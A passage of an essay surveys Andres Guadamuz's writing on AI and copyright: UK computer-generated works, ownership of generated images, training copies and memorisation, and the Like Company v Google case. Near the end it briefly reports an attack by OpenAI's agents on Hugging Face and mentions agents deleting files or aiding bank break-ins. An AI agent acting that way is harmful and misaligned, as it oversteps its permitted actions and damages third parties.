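Under section 9(3), someone still has to decide who made the arrangements. The magazine article described the British rule as giving authorship to the programmer, although in 2015 Guadamuz had treated himself, a user, as the author of the nightmare. The submission to WIPO tried to resolve this. In *Express Newspapers v Liverpool Daily Post*, a 1985 case about computer-generated grids of letters for a newspaper competition, the judge compared the computer to a pen, which is not the author of what someone writes with it. That comparison seems to favour the user. But in the video game *No Man's Sky*, a program generates new worlds as people play, and the developers claim all the rights in them.

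Guadamuz proposed deciding ownership case by case. In his view, whoever runs a program owns what it makes, whether that person wrote the program or obtained it, so Deep Dream images belong to the users rather than Google. The UK government takes much the same view of general-purpose AI and expects the author to be whoever typed the prompt.

This is sensible, but it weakens the argument about investment. If the user owns the tune, the company that spent millions on the system does not, so it has to make money by charging for access. OpenAI told the government that it would be unaffected if the protection disappeared, because it claims no copyright in what its models produce. The argument still applies to a company like Tencent, which runs its own system and publishes the results.

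A reader called Andy J found another weakness in 2019. He accepted section 9(3) for programs whose makers largely determine the result, but thought that a machine that learns from its own experience was too far removed from its makers. Giving them the copyright, he said, would be like giving the copyright in George Bernard Shaw's plays to the teacher who taught him to write. He preferred a new short-term right, lasting just long enough for investors to recover their money.

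### Should a believer in the commons want this?

The most awkward question came from an audience member at Gikii, Cédric, who asked why someone who believed in the commons would want machine-made works to have owners. If those works had no copyright, anyone could use an enormous supply of pictures and music without a licence. Cédric reminded Guadamuz of the question in a comment on TechnoLlama in May 2026.

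Guadamuz replied that his answer was still one of "long-term strategy but also pragmatism". He wrote that AI would improve until people could not easily detect its work, "so either we allow protection, or copyright collapses entirely".

He had set out part of the reasoning in 2019. Copyright in most countries does not depend on registration, so people assume that a song or a photograph has an owner. Suppose that machine-made music is free for anyone to use, and a composer sues a radio station for using her jingle without paying. The station can say that a program wrote it. If nobody can tell by listening, she has to find other proof that she wrote it, and a jingle may not earn enough to be worth the trouble. If machine-made jingles had owners too, the station could not use this excuse.

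This point has some merit, especially for cheap commercial work. But the composer may have drafts, recording files and emails, the kind of evidence courts already use when two people claim the same song. British law also presumes that the person named as author on a published work is its author, so the station would have to prove otherwise, at least when the work carries a name. The opposite abuse seems just as likely, with people generating jingles and claiming to have written them. That would result in too much copyright rather than a collapse.

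Even under section 9(3), a court would sometimes need to know who or what wrote the jingle, because computer-generated works get less protection. Their copyright lasts fifty years from creation, while a human author's lasts for life plus seventy years. Human authors also have moral rights, which do not apply to computer-generated works.

Guadamuz's own example of GPT-2 is more of a problem for his argument. If text generated from a single pasted sentence is unprotected even under his approach, someone still has to find out how much a person contributed to each work. His reply to Cédric works only if the law protects machine-made works whether or not they are original. Elsewhere in the WIPO submission he read section 9(3) that way, citing Lord Beaverbrook, a government minister, who told the House of Lords in 1988 that whoever made the arrangements "will not himself have made any personal,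 creative effort". But in the same submission he recommends testing each work for originality, which contradicts that reading. Only the reading without an originality test would prevent the collapse he predicts.

Copyright has not collapsed in the United States or the EU either, though they have no equivalent of section 9(3). The US Copyright Office asks applicants to disclose AI-generated material and has registered hundreds of works that contain some. This depends on applicants being honest, so it does not refute a long-term prediction, but it shows that there are options between full protection and collapse. Guadamuz was only replying to a comment on his blog, but his prediction still seems at odds with one of his own rules for arguing in public, "Only a Sith deals in absolutes". He had drawn up those rules in 2022, after hostile reactions to his statement that some AI works have copyright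 in Britain.

### Section 9(3) in late 2026

When the UK government introduced the provision in the 1980s, it wanted people to invest in artificial intelligence with confidence. It also had weather maps and statistical data in mind. It now doubts that either reason still holds, because AI works cost very little to make and a separate database right probably covers much of the data. The United States and China have no such provision and attract more AI investment than Britain.

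In the UK government's consultation, which closed in February 2025, 78 per cent of those who answered the relevant question in the online survey opposed keeping copyright protection for computer-generated works. Many feared that these works would flood the market and compete with human ones. Guadamuz had cited the same fear as a reason to keep the protection, since musicians and stock photographers cannot easily compete with works that are free. Neither side has much evidence, and removing the copyright in a generated jingle would not noticeably change the cost of generating another.

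The survey is a poor guide to public opinion, as fewer than half of the respondents answered these questions and many people in the creative industries sent template replies. Among the minority who answered a question about their own organisation, 41 per cent expected removing the protection to have a negative effect, most often because it would cause confusion. But almost nobody could show that they used it. Guadamuz had told WIPO that one advantage of the protection was that it had existed for a long time "without much incident", but the government saw little sign in that history that anyone needed it.

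In March 2026 it proposed to keep monitoring the protection and to remove it unless evidence of its value appears. Works that people make with the help of AI would keep their copyright if they are original. Sound recordings and films, which do not have to be original in this sense, would also keep theirs, even when AI generates them. Removal would mainly hurt people who want to own text and images that a machine made on its own.

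The report set no date, and Artquest, an advice service for artists, describes the removal as deferred. Section 9(3) remains in force. On 13 October 2026 Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee for culture and media, wrote to the minister for creative industries. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she complained that the government had yet to say what regulatory action it would take on AI and copyright, and asked which minister was now responsible.

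## Generative AI, training data and outputs, since 2022

In July 2022, OpenAI began selling access to DALL·E, a program that makes pictures from typed descriptions called prompts. Guadamuz had been writing about who owns AI-generated pictures since his Deep Dream experiment seven years earlier, and he started with the same question about DALL·E. On 25 July, in *DALL·E goes commercial, but what about copyright?*, Guadamuz (2022) examined OpenAI's terms of use. Under these terms, users owned their prompts and OpenAI owned the images, but users had an exclusive right to reproduce the images and could sell them.

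Guadamuz admired the drafting of OpenAI's terms, in which the company claimed to own the images by contract. That claim worked between OpenAI and its customers whether or not the images had any copyright. Andy J, who had criticised section 9(3) in 2019, pointed out in the comments on TechnoLlama that a contract binds only the people who make it, so the terms would not bind someone who copied a llama picture from the blog.

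OpenAI soon gave up the claim. The law firm Browne Jacobson (2022) described terms dated 3 November 2022 under which OpenAI assigned its rights in the images to the user. According to hearsay, Guadamuz's post helped bring this about, but he could not confirm it. The new terms came more than three months after the post, so the timing does little to confirm it either.

The comments mattered more for his own work. The day after the post appeared, a reader called andrewducker asked about the pictures OpenAI had used to create DALL·E, and another thought this was the biggest copyright question. Guadamuz replied, "stay tuned, writing an article about this".

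Guadamuz had worked on a related subject in 2012, when he and Diane Cabell wrote a report on data mining in British universities. Researchers use data mining software to find patterns in large collections of text, which they have to copy first. His new article, "A Scanner Darkly", divided AI copyright infringement into inputs (the training of a model) and outputs (what the model produces). He asked for feedback on a draft in *AI copyright infringement article now available for comment*, and *GRUR International* published the final version in 2024.

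Courts had decided almost nothing about generative AI when the article came out. When Guadamuz began writing a textbook chapter on AI and copyright in the summer of 2025, he found that quite a lot of his earlier writing was out of date. He went through the argument again on his blog, keeping the division into inputs and outputs.

### What training copies

To train a model, a company first collects a dataset, which may include billions of words from websites and books. It removes duplicates and errors and converts the rest into numbers. The model then guesses the next word in a passage, a formula measures how wrong the guess was, and the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its guesses. After a vast number of repetitions, the company has a file of weights it can use to answer prompts.

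Guadamuz accepted that somebody always makes a copy at the start, and called it "the original sin of all AI". For him, the legal question is whether anything justifies that copy. He also stressed how little each work contributes. His own blog is in the training data, and he considered the entire blog a minuscule part of the total.

This might be a reason to keep damages low, but it doesn't make the copying lawful. Copyright protects each work separately, so a company that copies a million books cannot defend itself against one author by saying that it also copied many others. The works becoming unrecognisable during cleaning doesn't help the company either, because it has already copied them by then.

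The better defence is that a copyright exception covers the copying. American courts apply fair use, weighing factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. The EU's 2019 text and data mining exception lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for automated analysis, unless the owner has opted out. A newspaper can opt out with a machine-readable notice on its website. Britain's exception covers only non-commercial research.

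Early American rulings, including *Bartz v. Anthropic* in 2025, leaned towards fair use for training but not for building a library of pirated books. Guadamuz saw America and Europe moving towards a shared rule that companies could train on works if they respected fair use in America and opt-outs in Europe, but could not take the works from pirate sites.

His evidence on the European side was the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. He had published an article on the Act and copyright earlier in 2025. The Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs, and to publish a summary of their training data. The code is voluntary, and signatories also promise not to bypass technical barriers such as paywalls. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had said they would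 sign, and Meta had refused. Guadamuz wrongly defined general-purpose models in the first version of his post as those that pose a systemic risk, and corrected this after a reader, Paul Keller, urged him to.

Rights holders criticised the code, and they have a good case against opt-outs generally. An illustrator has to know that the rule exists and mark her work in machine-readable form, but other people may have posted copies of her pictures on sites she doesn't control. Opting out also doesn't affect a model that has already been trained. Guadamuz thought lawmakers might try to impose a levy on training, as Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had proposed. A levy would at least pay people who never opted out.

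### Memorisation and outputs

An output may infringe copyright when it reproduces a substantial part of a work without permission. In the early lawsuits, copyright owners sued over training because they could rarely show such an output. Guadamuz wrote that when they could, they had usually prompted the model heavily to get it. By 2025 image models could easily generate famous characters, and Disney sued the image generator Midjourney almost entirely over its outputs. Guadamuz thought the case would be very difficult for Midjourney to defend.

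Because it is the user who asks for a picture of Pikachu, Guadamuz expected a dispute over whether the AI company is also liable. He thought courts would have to consider whether the company had done enough to prevent foreseeable infringement, for example by filtering prompts. The rules for search engines and hosting sites are only a partial guide, because those services index or store other people's material and do not generate their own.

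Inputs and outputs are hardest to separate when a model memorises a work. Suppose a song lyric appears so often in the training data that the model gives each correct word a probability of 99 per cent. The chance of fifty correct words in a row is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60 per cent. For a second lyric, with a probability of 50 per cent per word, the chance is less than one in a thousand trillion. Both lyrics may have been in the training data, but for practical purposes the model still contains only the first.

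Courts disagree about whether an AI model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London held, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, that an image model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the photographs. A week later a Munich court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had produced the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that the model itself contained copies, that the text and data mining exception did not cover them, and that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible for the outputs.

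In *We need to talk about the EU TDM exception and AI training*, Guadamuz (2025) compared the Munich ruling with an earlier German case that LAION, a nonprofit that assembles training datasets, had won against a photographer. The Munich ruling is the harder of the two to reconcile with his account of training. He wrote in 2025 that models do not keep copies of their training data, and repeated in March 2026 that a model "does not contain any copies as such". That is a fair description of what happens to most works, but it is not very convincing for song lyrics that a model reproduces word for word.

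Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, predict that American courts will look at how a model behaves and find that it contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. They call this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely result under current law. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits, though he had no clients by July 2026. This test fits the two lyrics well, but a company could release a model without knowing which works it "contains" until somebody extracts one. In August 2026 Guadamuz (2026) told readers that his blog had been quiet because he was writing an article on memorisation.

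His 2026 book chapter on voice cloning, "Do You Own Your Own Voice?", covers a case in which training data and outputs raise different copyright questions. Copyright protects a recording of a singer but generally not the sound of her voice. A company that trains a cloning program on her recordings has copied them, but the clone can sing a new song without reproducing any of them. To challenge the new song, she would probably have to rely on a law other than copyright.

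### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

The first case on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice arose from a chatbot's summary of a news article. On 21 July 2023 Balaton Környéke, a regional news site, published a 579-word article about Kozsó, a Hungarian pop singer who wanted to introduce dolphins to Lake Balaton. Like Company, which owns the site, asked Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, to summarise the article in Hungarian, and got a detailed and accurate summary. The company sued Google's Irish subsidiary, and in April 2025 a Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice. Two were about training, including whether the text and data mining exception covers it, and two were about the chatbot's answers.

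Since 2019 press publishers in the EU have had their own right over the online use of their articles, apart from very short extracts. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) summarises their complaint that chatbots take their articles without permission or payment and then offer readers a substitute. Google denied infringement. According to Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*, Google argued that the articles were already online, so the answers reached no "new public", and that any resemblance was incidental or due to hallucination, the tendency of chatbots to make things up.

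The questions about training had little to do with the dolphin article, because the version of Gemini involved had a knowledge cut-off of February 2023, five months before the article appeared. The chatbot probably found the article by retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches the web when the user asks a question, adds the relevant passages to the prompt, and has the model write an answer from them. *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?*, an early commentary published by Wolters Kluwer, called the connection between the training question and the facts "spurious at best".

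Guadamuz watched a recording of the hearing of 10 March 2026 and stopped it when Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General, began asking Google about territory. An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes a solution to the judges. Copyright is national, so Google argued that Hungarian law might apply to an answer given in Hungary but could not apply to training done elsewhere. Szpunar suggested that the court might have to consider the whole chain of actions together.

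Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?*, called this a bomb. Szpunar had compared the situation to printing a book illegally in one country and distributing it in another. Guadamuz replied that training turns the copy into something else, a model, and compared the situation instead to reading a book in one country and reciting or summarising it in another. He feared that courts would otherwise treat any use of a model as an extension of its training, even when the output reproduced nothing. He added that an answer based on a web search may have no connection with the training data.

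The last argument is the strongest, and it fits the dolphin article exactly. The comparison with a reader works less well for memorised lyrics. Rights holders also have a reason to want the acts considered together, because otherwise a company could train its model in the country with the most lenient law and sell the answers everywhere else.

Guadamuz was also one of six scholars who wrote a long article on the case for the *Journal of World Intellectual Property*, which he edits. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, Frosio and colleagues, 2026) concludes that training is not as such reproduction, and that the exception would cover it anyway unless the owner had validly opted out. It also concludes that short paraphrased summaries do not infringe the publishers' right, and that users, not chatbot providers, are responsible for outputs. All four conclusions favour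 Google, which the article lists as its source of funding. The authors also say that creators must receive adequate payment, and they support various proposals for achieving that.

The funding does not make the reasoning wrong, and scholars without such funding have also raised concerns. The European Copyright Society, an academic group that takes no money from interested parties, warned in its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy. In that economy, multinationals from outside Europe would sell AI as a service, and creators might still have no say and no fair share of the revenue.

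But two of the joint article's conclusions are bolder than what Guadamuz had written alone. In 2025 he said that training always involves a copy, and the joint article also concedes that temporary copies "necessarily exist" in the process. He had also expected courts to ask whether the company took enough precautions. Making the user responsible is odd here, because the user who asked for the summary was the publisher itself.

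Szpunar's opinion, delivered on 3 November 2026, was closer to Guadamuz's own posts than to the joint article. Despite his questions at the hearing, he analysed training and the chatbot's answers separately, and he found that training involves reproduction. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised the judges not to answer the training questions, since nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He added for completeness that the text and data mining exception generally permits training.

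His advice on chatbot answers was less favourable to Google. The publishers' right protects the way an article expresses the news, but not the facts. In his view, whether a chatbot infringes the right to control copying depends on whether it obtained the article unlawfully, such as by bypassing a paywall, and on whether its answer recognisably reuses so much of the article's expression that the user no longer needs the original. He considered the company liable if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them.

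Like Company could still lose on this test. If the summary reported Kozsó's plan in fresh words, it took only facts, even if nobody then visited the site. Those lost visits are the publishers' main complaint. Kitson (2026), in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, thought a ruling against Google could throw online media "a lifeline", because Google might have to pay for their articles. That depends on whether publishers are in a position to refuse. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objected that the opinion assumes they have bargaining power, although no competition authority has found that they have any.

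Guadamuz does not seem to have published a response to the opinion, which does not bind the judges. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the case as under deliberation.

### Cafés, extinction and consciousness

Guadamuz (2026) returned to the question of ownership on 5 December 2026 in *The future of the creative industries and AI*, a post about what happens when AI produces much of the world's code and music. He largely agreed with Lemley that AI coding could erode copyright in software, partly because new machine-written code may have no owner. He thought lawmakers would have to change the rules on authorship or accept software without copyright.

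Guadamuz imagined a café that plays AI-generated songs to avoid paying royalties. He wrote that most customers wouldn't care and that the coffee might get slightly cheaper. Collecting societies such as GEMA would lose the income. In Britain, the owner of a recording could still charge the café, because the government plans to keep copyright in sound recordings even when AI generates them, though competition between AI music companies might push the price close to zero.

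In 2026 Guadamuz wrote more than usual about subjects outside copyright. In June, he admitted in *Copyright implications of super-intelligence* (Guadamuz, 2026) that he had not really written about machine consciousness or superintelligence before, and that some of the questions were entirely outside his expertise. He wrote about machine consciousness again in July, and in September he set out his general views on AI so that he could refer to them in future debates.

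In *Some things I believe about AI, until further notice*, Guadamuz (2026) wrote that he did not expect AI to wipe out humanity. A former Anthropic employee's estimate of a 10 per cent risk was widely reported that week, but Guadamuz declined to give a number because he had nothing to base one on. He did not rule extinction out, but he found the scenarios speculative and considered the probability "very low". Declining to be precise is reasonable, but "very low" is also an estimate, and he did not explain its basis.

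He worries more about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, because they could delete someone's files or help criminals break into a bank. His example was the recent attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He is more sceptical about social harms. He thinks the tragedies people attribute to chatbots look isolated so far, and that fears of AI making everyone stupid are largely overblown.

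He rejects the description of AI as "spicy autocomplete", but does not think present systems are sentient. He believes some form of self-awareness is inevitable, and will come sooner than he used to think, because he sees no clear line between growing capability and awareness and has yet to read a convincing argument that sentient AI is impossible. Those reasons support the claim that AI could become self-aware, but not that it inevitably will. He told readers that he was not claiming expertise and might change his mind.
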